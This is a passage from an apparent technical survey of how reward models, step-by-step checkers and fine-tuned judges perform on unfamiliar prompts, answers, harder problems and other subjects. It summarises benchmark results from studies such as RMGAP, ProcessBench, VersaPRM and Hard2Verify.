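In the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they were among the worst for training. The top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while a reward model that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1. If we leave out the three deliberately poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and result after PPO works out at about −0.7. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and it persisted when they changed the penalty for diverging from the starting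 policy.

The difference between the two uses fits the over-optimisation curve. Choosing among 16 answers barely moves the policy (a KL of about 1.8), so the reward model scores answers like those in a benchmark. PPO can move the policy much further, to answers that no benchmark covers.

It is less clear why the reward model's base matters so much. Unfamiliar training data can't be the whole explanation, since one Llama-based reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as several Tulu-based ones and still scored lower, at 56.4 against roughly 60. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they were built on or its close relatives. That might make a related reward model more sensitive to differences among the policy's own answers, but nobody has tested this.

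The two bases are fairly similar, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Reward models from an unrelated family might do even worse, but the study excluded them because PPO is awkward to run when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers. The study also covers only one starting policy and one training method. Still, Malik and colleagues seem right to advise developers who want to train a policy to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

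## Reward models ranking answers to unfamiliar prompts

A reward model can score unfamiliar material wrongly even when nobody trains or selects answers for a high score. For example, a developer might use it only to compare two finished chatbots or filter a dataset, on prompts or styles that its training data didn't cover. Optimisation pressure can't explain mistakes in these cases, so they come more directly from what the reward model learned and how it computes its score.

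### Changing the prompt or the answer

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues changed prompts and answers separately. They used a small reward model trained on human preferences between English summaries. They machine-translated the documents, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and assumed that the better summary stayed better in translation.

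| Document (prompt) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Unfamiliar answers hurt performance much more than unfamiliar prompts. Translating the documents (the prompts) lowered accuracy by 2 points and slightly improved calibration, while translating the summaries (the answers) lowered accuracy by almost 7 points and made calibration clearly worse.

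The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, at increasing rates. As the summaries became more garbled, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Confidence then fell closer to accuracy, and calibration was better on badly garbled summaries than on clean text. Good calibration doesn't make a judge useful, since one that reports 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing between two summaries. Mildly unfamiliar text is more dangerous because the model is overconfident on it. The translations were in this range, with results similar to those for text with about 15% of its words altered.

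Garbling the documents reduced accuracy less than the researchers had expected, even when the documents were completely random. They conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. But a judge whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would also do well on this test, and it could never detect that an answer was meant for a different question. The study used one small model on one task, so it can't show how common this insensitivity is.

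LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using the energy score $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is high when both scores are low. A pair with translated summaries had higher energy than an ordinary pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When only the documents were translated, the figure was 63%. Energy is therefore too weak a signal to flag individual pairs reliably, and low scores can also mean that both answers are bad.

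### Two ways to read a score from a language model

Translation changes the words but mostly keeps the meaning, so it isn't obvious why it lowers accuracy so much. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a reward model's sensitivity to wording depends heavily on how it computes its score. They compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

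An *explicit* reward model has a separate scoring head. The language model turns the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a hidden state $h_{x,y}$, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the head computes a weighted sum of those numbers.

An *implicit* reward model has no such head. Methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs produce one as a by-product, and its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to the answer's tokens:

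$$r_{\mathrm{IM}}(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model after training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before training, and $\beta$ a fixed scale. An answer scores well if training made that exact sequence of tokens more likely. This method is convenient, but Lin and colleagues, among others, had already found that implicit reward models tend to be less accurate, especially out of domain.

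To see why, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a prompt $x$, with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, changes the score of a different answer $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden states fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$h_{x',y'}\cdot\big(h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

The model represents each answer only by its hidden states, so whatever it learns about one phrasing carries over to others with similar hidden states.

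In the implicit model, the particular tokens matter too. For answers of a single token, their formula reduces to a change proportional to

$$(h_{x'}\cdot h_x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y'=y^+]-\mathbb{1}[y'=y^-]+\pi(y^-\mid x')-\pi(y^+\mid x')\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data prefers "yes" to "no", and the model must then rank "certainly" against "never". Neither word was in the training data, so the first two terms are zero, and the other two are the same for both words. Their scores therefore move together, and the model never learns which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% in this setting. An explicit model can get the pair right if the hidden states put "certainly" on the same side as "yes".

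An implicit reward model can do worse than chance on longer answers. Making one wording more likely takes probability from others that could appear in its place, and paraphrases are among the most likely of these. A training step that raises a good answer's score can therefore lower the score of another answer with the same meaning.

In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, always labelled as better, and four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model learned these perfectly. On paraphrases of the eight answers, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

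They then trained both kinds on real preference data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
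| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row fits the theory best, since a change of benchmark within mathematics reduced the implicit models to guessing and left the explicit ones unharmed. But explicit models are not immune to rewording, which cost them almost 9 points on chat. After training on chat, the implicit models were also 10 points better on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The advantage of explicit models therefore applies to new wording and does not extend to every new subject. (In the last row, the two kinds are level only because both are close to chance.)

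### Does an implicit model have to write good answers?

Other researchers had suggested instead that implicit reward models may do worse because their task is harder. An implicit reward model is also a text generator, and raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to write it. Writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. Swamy and colleagues had used this difference in difficulty in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why policies trained directly on preferences often perform worse than those trained with a separate reward model.

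Razin and colleagues first show mathematically that an implicit reward model can judge answers well while almost never writing a correct one. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 3, that factor is about 20, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would end with a chance of at most about one in 50 million.

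The researchers then tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model, each built on a language model with 1 billion parameters, to tell real cycles from other orderings of the points. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. However, the implicit model generated no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

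This is strong evidence that the rival explanation doesn't account for judging accuracy. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, the gap could still help explain differences between the policies the two approaches produce.

### When the request decides which answer is best

The tests so far assume that a good answer is good for everyone. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can follow a change in what the user wants. They built 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety:

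1. They took a prompt from an existing benchmark and had language models write four answers in clearly different styles. The styles varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
2. Another model read all four answers and wrote a new request for each, designed so that only that answer would suit it. One item is about the meaning of "armed robbery". A request for a precise legal definition calls for a short, formal answer, and a request from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a long, casual one.
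3. They added two paraphrases of every request.

Each answer in RMGAP is the right choice for only one of the four requests, so judging general quality doesn't help. A judge that ignored the request and always ranked the answers in the same order would get half the pairs right and pick the best of the four a quarter of the time. RMGAP is therefore a much better test of whether a judge uses the prompt than garbling the prompt is.

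None of the 24 reward models did very well. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs and picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. Having four answers to choose from lowers scores by itself, as it does in RewardBench 2, and a model with 70% accuracy on pairs would pick the best of four only 34% of the time if its errors were independent. The 49.2% figure is therefore weak evidence for Zhou and Li's view that choosing among several answers is a separate weakness.

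In the Tulu 3 8B family, an implicit reward model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly and an explicit one ranked 62.7% correctly, which agrees with Razin's results on ordinary chat. The implicit model was therefore not much more accurate than a judge that ignores the request.

Paraphrasing the request often changed the judges' rankings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers in the same order for all three phrasings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model that Zhou and Li prompted to list the answers in order, was almost as accurate on pairs (69.8%) but gave identical rankings in only 16% of cases. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. It also isn't enough to evaluate a judge, because one that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent.

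RMGAP's main weakness is that language models wrote the requests and the answers, and other language models did most of the quality control. Zhou and Li inspected a random fifth of the items by hand. Without a human score on the same task, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors are real mistakes and how many come from requests that two answers suit equally well.

### Searching for disagreements

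Most answer pairs in a fixed benchmark are easy enough that good reward models agree on them, so those pairs are little help in telling which model is better. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) selects the pairs on which two reward models disagree most and collects verdicts only on those.

They drew 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, which a language model had rewritten to be harder and less likely to match anyone's training data. Five models, chosen at random from a pool of 20, answered each prompt. Ten reward models then scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$ and answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, the disagreement is

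$$D=\big|\,[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)]-[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\,\big|$$

If $A$ scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 while $B$ scores them 0.3 and 0.7, then $A$ prefers the first by 0.7 and $B$ prefers the second by 0.4, so $D$ is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, the researchers kept the ten answer pairs with the largest $D$. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of these 450 pairs. Judging everything would have required 10,000 verdicts. The ranking of reward models stayed nearly the same across five repetitions with new prompts and answers, but it was less consistent when answer pairs were selected at random.

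The results contradict RMGAP. Four reward models appear in the main results of both:

| Reward model | RMGAP, pairs right | Agreement with the arbiter | Place among Luo's ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 37.6% | 7th |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0% | 24.9% | 10th |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 49.9% | 4th |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 44.1% | 6th |

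A reward model with a low percentage can still be right on most ordinary pairs. In almost every selected pair, the two reward models prefer different answers, so one is right whenever the other is wrong. The ten agreement rates therefore average 50%, and would even if all ten models were excellent. An agreement of 24.9% means that a reward model was usually wrong in its most extreme disagreements with the other models in this comparison. RewardBench 2 also ranked the second model in the table much higher than Luo's method did.

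Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks overstate how robust such reward models are. Whether they are right depends on the arbiter, Claude, which is itself a frozen judge working on pairs chosen for being contentious. The evidence for its validity is that, on a subset of 200 pairs, it agreed with two other language models 95% and 96% of the time, and with the majority vote of three language-technology researchers 94.5% of the time.

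Agreement with people is the more useful check, since language models may share the same biases. It suggests that these pairs are much less contentious for people than for reward models. An error rate of about 5% couldn't produce the gap between 25% and the winner's 92%, though it could easily reorder models a few points apart.

The harder problem is that the arbiter and the three researchers may share the same preferences. In one published example, two answers to a question about a single lemming jumping off a cliff both correctly explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork reward model chose the shorter answer and Claude chose the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues count this as length bias in the reward model, but it could equally be a reasonable preference for brevity. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models favour shorter answers, and an arbiter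 that favours thorough ones would mark such models down. A stronger test would use questions with checkable answers, or specialists' verdicts where the subject needs them.

Reward models can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with generalisation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Gemma favoured "communion" (warmth and connection). The top two models in Luo's ranking were built on Gemma, but they were also by far the largest, so size may be the simpler explanation for their rank.

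### Training for unfamiliar material

Most of the proposed remedies try to stop preference training from damaging what the language model already knew. A new scoring head starts with random weights, and the early corrections it sends back through the network can distort useful hidden states. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original text-generation head alongside the new one and trained both:

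$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{text}}$$

In the most effective version, called GRM, $L_{\mathrm{text}}$ is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the preferred answers. These token probabilities serve only to protect the hidden states, and the score still comes from the separate head.

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary reward model on data similar to the training set (73.2% against 72.1%). Its advantage was larger on two unfamiliar test sets (79.8% against 73.4%, and 73.4% against 71.2%). With 40,000 pairs, its gains on those two sets grew to 8.4 and 3.9 points, and it beat an ordinary reward model trained on ten times as much data. Freezing the language model and training only a new head did worse than ordinary training on all three sets, so the hidden states need to adapt.

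Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model called SMORM on preference pairs and on more detailed labels that rate separate attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. One head learns from the pairs and another predicts the ratings. Both heads use the same hidden states, so training on the ratings can improve the preference score even if a developer later ignores the attribute head.

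The main out-of-domain test applied optimisation pressure, using prompts from a different collection than the training data. Each reward model selected the best of up to 405 answers, and a larger "gold" model judged the selections. As the number of candidates grew, GRM's choices got worse while SMORM's kept improving. SMORM also did best in reinforcement learning. GRM's better accuracy on two unfamiliar test sets had therefore not made it safe to optimise against on unfamiliar prompts. Training SMORM's two heads as separate models and combining their scores worked less well. In the best-of-N test, that combination did worse than an ordinary reward model because the attribute model was weak on its own.

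Other remedies have had mixed results. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of the pairs their search found, using Claude's verdicts as labels. Its overall RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9, but its score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist judges for separate subjects, then trains a single model to imitate them. Compared with training one model on all subjects together, this improved best-of-N selection for creative writing by 5.3 points, to 52.3%, but lowered accuracy on pairs of creative texts from 67.7% to 65.0%.

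Reward models may also have to learn from unreliable labels, for instance when the work is too hard for people to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied a simplified version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Reward models did better when the strong model was first trained to generate the texts in the preference data. Combined with one other technique, this recovered roughly 30–40% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on true labels.

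Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, checked whether such gains survive a change of dataset. They trained a small reward model on human labels, had it label more pairs from the same dataset, and trained a larger model on those labels. Then they tested the larger model on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring, adds a penalty when the larger model's hidden states drift from those of a frozen copy of the original language model:

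$$L=L_{\mathrm{preference}}+\lambda\,\lVert h-h_{\mathrm{original}}\rVert^2$$

In one setting, with Llama models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the larger model beat its small teacher by 1.5 and 4.8 points on two unfamiliar datasets after ordinary training. Anchoring increased these leads to 8.2 and 7.9 points. Keeping the network's weights close to their starting values instead gave leads of 4.2 and 9.0 points, so part of the benefit comes from constraining training in general.

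This was one of the more favourable settings. When Qwen models were trained on the same dataset, the larger model matched its teacher on one unfamiliar dataset with ordinary training but fell 2.6 points behind with anchoring. Averaged over all the changes of dataset, the shortfall from the best available performance was 6.4 points with ordinary training and 5.5 with anchoring. About 5.2 points of either shortfall would have remained even if the larger model had learned from human labels on the original dataset. Anchoring removed most of the extra loss caused by weak labels but did not reduce the loss from changing datasets. Better training on the original data may be unable to remove some of that remaining loss, because the datasets have different annotation rules, which can lead annotators to prefer different answers.

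## Step-by-step checkers used on harder problems and other subjects

A *process reward model*, or step checker, scores each step of a worked solution, whereas the reward models described so far give the whole answer one score. A step checker should therefore be able to show where the reasoning goes wrong. It might also hold up as problems get harder, because an invalid deduction is invalid however hard the problem is. Most step checkers were trained on school and competition mathematics. Researchers have since tested them on olympiad problems and on subjects as distant as law.

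### How step scores choose an answer

Developers train a step checker on solutions whose steps carry labels. They get the labels in one of three ways:

- People mark every step. PRM800K, a widely used dataset of competition problems, is of this kind.
- A language model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the label depends on how often these *rollouts* reach the known final answer.
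- A stronger language model reads the solution and picks out the first bad step.

Labels from a stronger model are cheap, but the model needs a lot of help. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, checked a sample by hand and agreed with the labels on 83% of the solutions that the model had passed and 70% of those it had failed. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its instructions, the 83% fell to 7%. (Human labels aren't perfect either. The same researchers cite an estimate of around 80% accuracy for PRM800K.)

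After training, the checker gives each step $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being correct. The score for the whole solution is usually the minimum or the product of these:

$$\text{minimum}=\min_i p_i,\qquad \text{product}=\prod_i p_i$$

Suppose solution A has three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, and solution B has six steps that all score 0.80. B ranks higher by the minimum score (0.80 against 0.60), but A ranks higher by the product (0.54 against 0.26). The minimum depends only on the weakest step, while every score below 1 lowers the product, which therefore penalises long solutions.

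Best-of-N can use this score directly. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The usual baseline is plain majority voting, which counts the solutions that reach each answer and needs no checker.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, give an example in which plain and weighted voting pick different answers. The problem is to find the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. Their model answered 36 metres in 139 solutions, apparently by dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units, and gave the correct answer, 10 metres, in 99. Plain voting therefore picks 36 metres. Weighted voting picks 10 metres, because the scores of the 99 solutions added up to 23.7 and those of the 139 to 11.3.

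### Training on easier problems

The checker in that example had trained only on easier problems. Sun and colleagues simulated a future in which people can reliably mark easy work but not the hardest work. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They used levels 1 to 3 to train both the model that writes solutions and the evaluators that score them, then tested them on 500 problems from all five levels.

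Weighted voting beat plain voting, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier problems. When a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions per problem, choosing among them by the evaluator's scores gave 52.5% correct over all levels. The best result for plain voting among models trained on the easy levels was 46.0%, with 256 solutions, so part of the difference may come from the extra solutions. Even a 7-billion-parameter evaluator improved the 34-billion-parameter model's answers.

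Sun and colleagues attribute this to the gap, discussed earlier, between judging an answer and writing one. Their examples fit the explanation well, because confusing hours with seconds is the same mistake at level 5 as at level 2.

The evaluator helped less when its scores were used for training. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on problems of all levels, and only the evaluator scored the hard ones. Accuracy on levels 4 and 5 rose from 12.2% to 14.9% with one training dataset and from 14.9% to 16.0% with another. The second gain is about three problems out of roughly 260. With another training method, adding the hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. The evidence is therefore much better for using the evaluator to choose among solutions than for training on its scores. The increase in difficulty was modest, because the hard problems came from the same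 collection as the easy ones.

### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether checkers can find errors, whereas choosing better answers tests them only indirectly. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions that 12 language models had written to problems from four datasets. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30%.

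The checker has to name the same step, or report that there is no error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a checker that passes every solution scores zero.

| Checker | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
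| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Even an equally good checker should do somewhat worse on the olympiad sets than on GSM8K, because flawed solutions average almost nine steps instead of about five, so there are more ways to pick the wrong step. The decline varies a lot between checkers, though. On grade-school problems, Skywork's checker was slightly better than the one trained on human labels, but on olympiad problems it was less than half as good, although both started from the Qwen2.5-Math family.

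The checkers also failed in different ways. On Omni-MATH, the checker trained on human labels still passed 86% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 30% of the flawed ones. Skywork's checker found the first error in 14% of the flawed solutions and passed only 42% of the sound ones, so it was wrong about most solutions in both groups.

Rollout labels are based on whether a step leads to the right answer, which works less well on hard problems. Among solutions with the correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Leading to the right answer is therefore good evidence that a step is correct on grade-school problems but poor evidence on olympiad problems. This cue changes its meaning on harder problems, much as length did for the length judge. Zheng and colleagues add that rollout labels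 depend on the model that completes the solutions, so they may not suit steps that another model wrote.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also suggests that a checker's performance depends on its training labels. It reports that a checker trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and that the best overall result came from a checker with additional large-scale step supervision.

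### Law, biology and other subjects

Zeng and colleagues took checkers trained on mathematics and tested them on the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. They used about 150 questions per category and 16 solutions per question from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the accuracy of plain majority voting and the percentage points added by weighted voting, with each solution scored by its lowest step score. The range in the table covers five checkers trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM is one of these five, trained further on all the subjects.

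| Subject | Plain voting | Gain, five maths checkers | Gain, VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 1.7 to 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 2.3 to 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 0.5 to 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | −1.0 to 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | 0.3 to 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Business | 61.3% | 0.6 to 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Economics | 62.0% | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | −0.2 to 1.0 | 4.6 |
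| Health | 63.4% | −0.4 to 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 to 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Law | 35.9% | −0.2 to 1.3 | 7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | −0.2 to 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.3 to 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Other | 55.5% | −0.1 to 1.5 | 3.5 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so most of the gains outside mathematics, physics and chemistry amount to one question or less. The lack of large losses is not reassuring, because a checker that gave every solution the same score would leave the vote unchanged and so also show no gain or loss. With best-of-N, where the checker alone picks the answer, the open-source maths checkers failed to beat plain voting outside mathematics.

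VersaPRM gained almost 8 points in law from the same solutions, so there was room for improvement in these subjects. But its training questions came from the same 14 categories, so its results show that training on a subject helps and are weak evidence about subjects it hasn't seen. Familiarity with the question format doesn't explain the whole gain. When Zeng and colleagues trained one checker on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random mixture of the same size, the second worked better, even slightly better in mathematics.

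Harder problems and different subjects seem to cause different difficulties. On a harder problem, the rules for a valid step stay the same, but the solution is longer, the errors are probably subtler, and a correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning. In a different subject, a step may be simple but depend on a fact the checker never learned. Performance drops less in physics than in law, presumably because many physics steps are calculations. Zeng and colleagues also found that a checker built on a maths-specialised Qwen model benefited less from the mixed data than one built on Llama, which they attribute to Qwen's weaker general knowledge.

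Missing subject knowledge can't be the whole problem, however. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that adding planning problems to the training data improved step checking in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, and that these gains were larger than the gain in mathematics. Planning problems teach no biology, so the checkers must have learned something more general about following an argument. *ContextPRM* (2025) applies the same idea by training a checker on whether steps fit together rather than on whether each is correct, and reports gains in non-mathematical subjects. The obvious risk is that such a checker will accept a solution that follows logically from a false premise.

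### Checkers that reason in words

A newer kind of checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), for example, describes how to turn an open reasoning model into a step checker with a small amount of extra training. Earlier results on ProcessBench had suggested that reasoning first would help, because the prompted reasoning model o1-mini did far better than any of the trained checkers.

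In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used even harder problems. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts then spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading step checker that doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on Hard2Verify.

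The drop from 78.3 to 37.3 reflects several changes. The problems were harder (question shift), and stronger models had written the solutions (response shift). The marking was also stricter. A step counted as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake, whereas many step checkers had learned to predict only whether a step could lead to the right answer.

The weaker prompted models failed by accepting nearly every step. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for marking individual steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a vote over as many as 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss model made little difference.

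Claude Sonnet 4 solved the fewest problems, and all three models found its mistakes the easiest to catch when acting as checkers. A frozen checker would therefore probably miss more errors as the models it checks improve, even on the same problems. Models that were better at solving such problems were also generally better at checking solutions, so newer models should make better checkers.

Outside mathematics, the results are less favourable to step-by-step checking. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared step checkers with whole-answer checkers, each with and without written reasoning. In mathematics, written reasoning improved both kinds, and the step checker was better when neither used it. Across MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the two kinds were about equal without written reasoning. With it, the whole-answer checker was the best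 of the four and the step checker was the worst.

All four had trained on those subjects, so unfamiliar material can't be the reason. Lee and colleagues blame long solutions and noisy labels. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it accepts 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 55% of correct thirty-step ones. Their training method also discarded any example in which the written verdicts didn't match the step labels. This removed many long solutions, so the reasoning step checker trained on shorter solutions than it later had to judge. The checker tended to help less in subjects where this length mismatch was larger (a correlation of −0.63). Loosening the filter didn't remove much of the mismatch or improve the results, so this part of the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

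Reasoning seems to narrow the gap between subjects. On medical and legal exams outside the training data, both reasoning checkers clearly beat the two without reasoning. But the whole-answer reasoning checker took over 100 times as long per solution as a checker without reasoning, which matters when there are many solutions to score.

Some gaps between subjects remain in the latest work. *GPRM* (2026) presents a step checker with 4 billion parameters that scored 0.71 on competition mathematics but 0.58 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its small size doesn't clearly explain the lower science score, because reward models with 70 and 340 billion parameters scored 0.59 and 0.57 on the same questions.

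### Picking a good solution without finding the error

A checker can improve the choice of answer even if it misses most errors. Suppose 7 of 16 solutions give the right answer and 9 give the same wrong one. The checker detects the error in three of the wrong solutions and scores them 0.1 each. It misses the error in the other six and scores them 0.9 each, the same as the correct solutions. Weighted voting then picks the right answer, by 6.3 to 5.7.

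Sun and colleagues tested judgments of steps and final outcomes separately. Their step checker classified 80.4% of individual steps correctly but only 63.5% of final outcomes. An evaluator trained only on final answers did worse on steps (64.3%) and better on outcomes (71.7%). They warn that being better at judging steps does not necessarily make an evaluator more useful for improving answers. Zheng and colleagues note that best-of-N results depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions.

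The two abilities can even conflict. Lee and colleagues argue that step checkers are too harsh on solutions that recover from an early mistake. Their evidence is that step checkers are especially bad at accepting the 521 ProcessBench solutions (15.3% of the total) that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues count these same solutions as flawed work that a checker should catch, so a checker that rejects all 521 does well on their test and badly on Lee and colleagues' test. Some of the solutions may be real recoveries, while in others the model may have guessed or made two errors that cancelled out.

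Best-of-N is therefore a reasonable test for a developer who only wants more correct answers. Written proofs have no short answer to vote on, and a computer can check them only if they are in a formal language. Someone who wants to vet written proofs needs to test the checker on solutions with marked errors.

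## Fine-tuned judges grading answers from newer models

Developers fine-tune a language model as a judge using answers from the models available at the time. The judge then compares answers from newer models, which make fewer mistakes and probably different ones. Singh and colleagues studied the "shelf life" of such judges and found that accuracy fell by a few points in competition mathematics. Part of the loss seems to arise because newer models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot.

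### Training a judge to pick the better answer

The judge receives a question $Q$ and two answers, $R_1$ and $R_2$. It usually writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict, "A" or "B". Singh and colleagues trained their judges like this:

1. They paired a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same question, so the right verdict was known.
2. GPT-4o, acting as a teacher, judged each pair several times, with an explanation each time.
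3. They sorted the teacher's judgements into right and wrong ones, and kept only the pairs that had at least one of each.
4. They trained the judge on these judgements, using one of three recipes.

The first recipe, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of the teacher's correct judgements. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a correct judgement relative to an incorrect one on the same pair. The third adds the two losses with equal weight. Because of step 3, no judge was trained on pairs that GPT-4o always got wrong, which are presumably the hardest.

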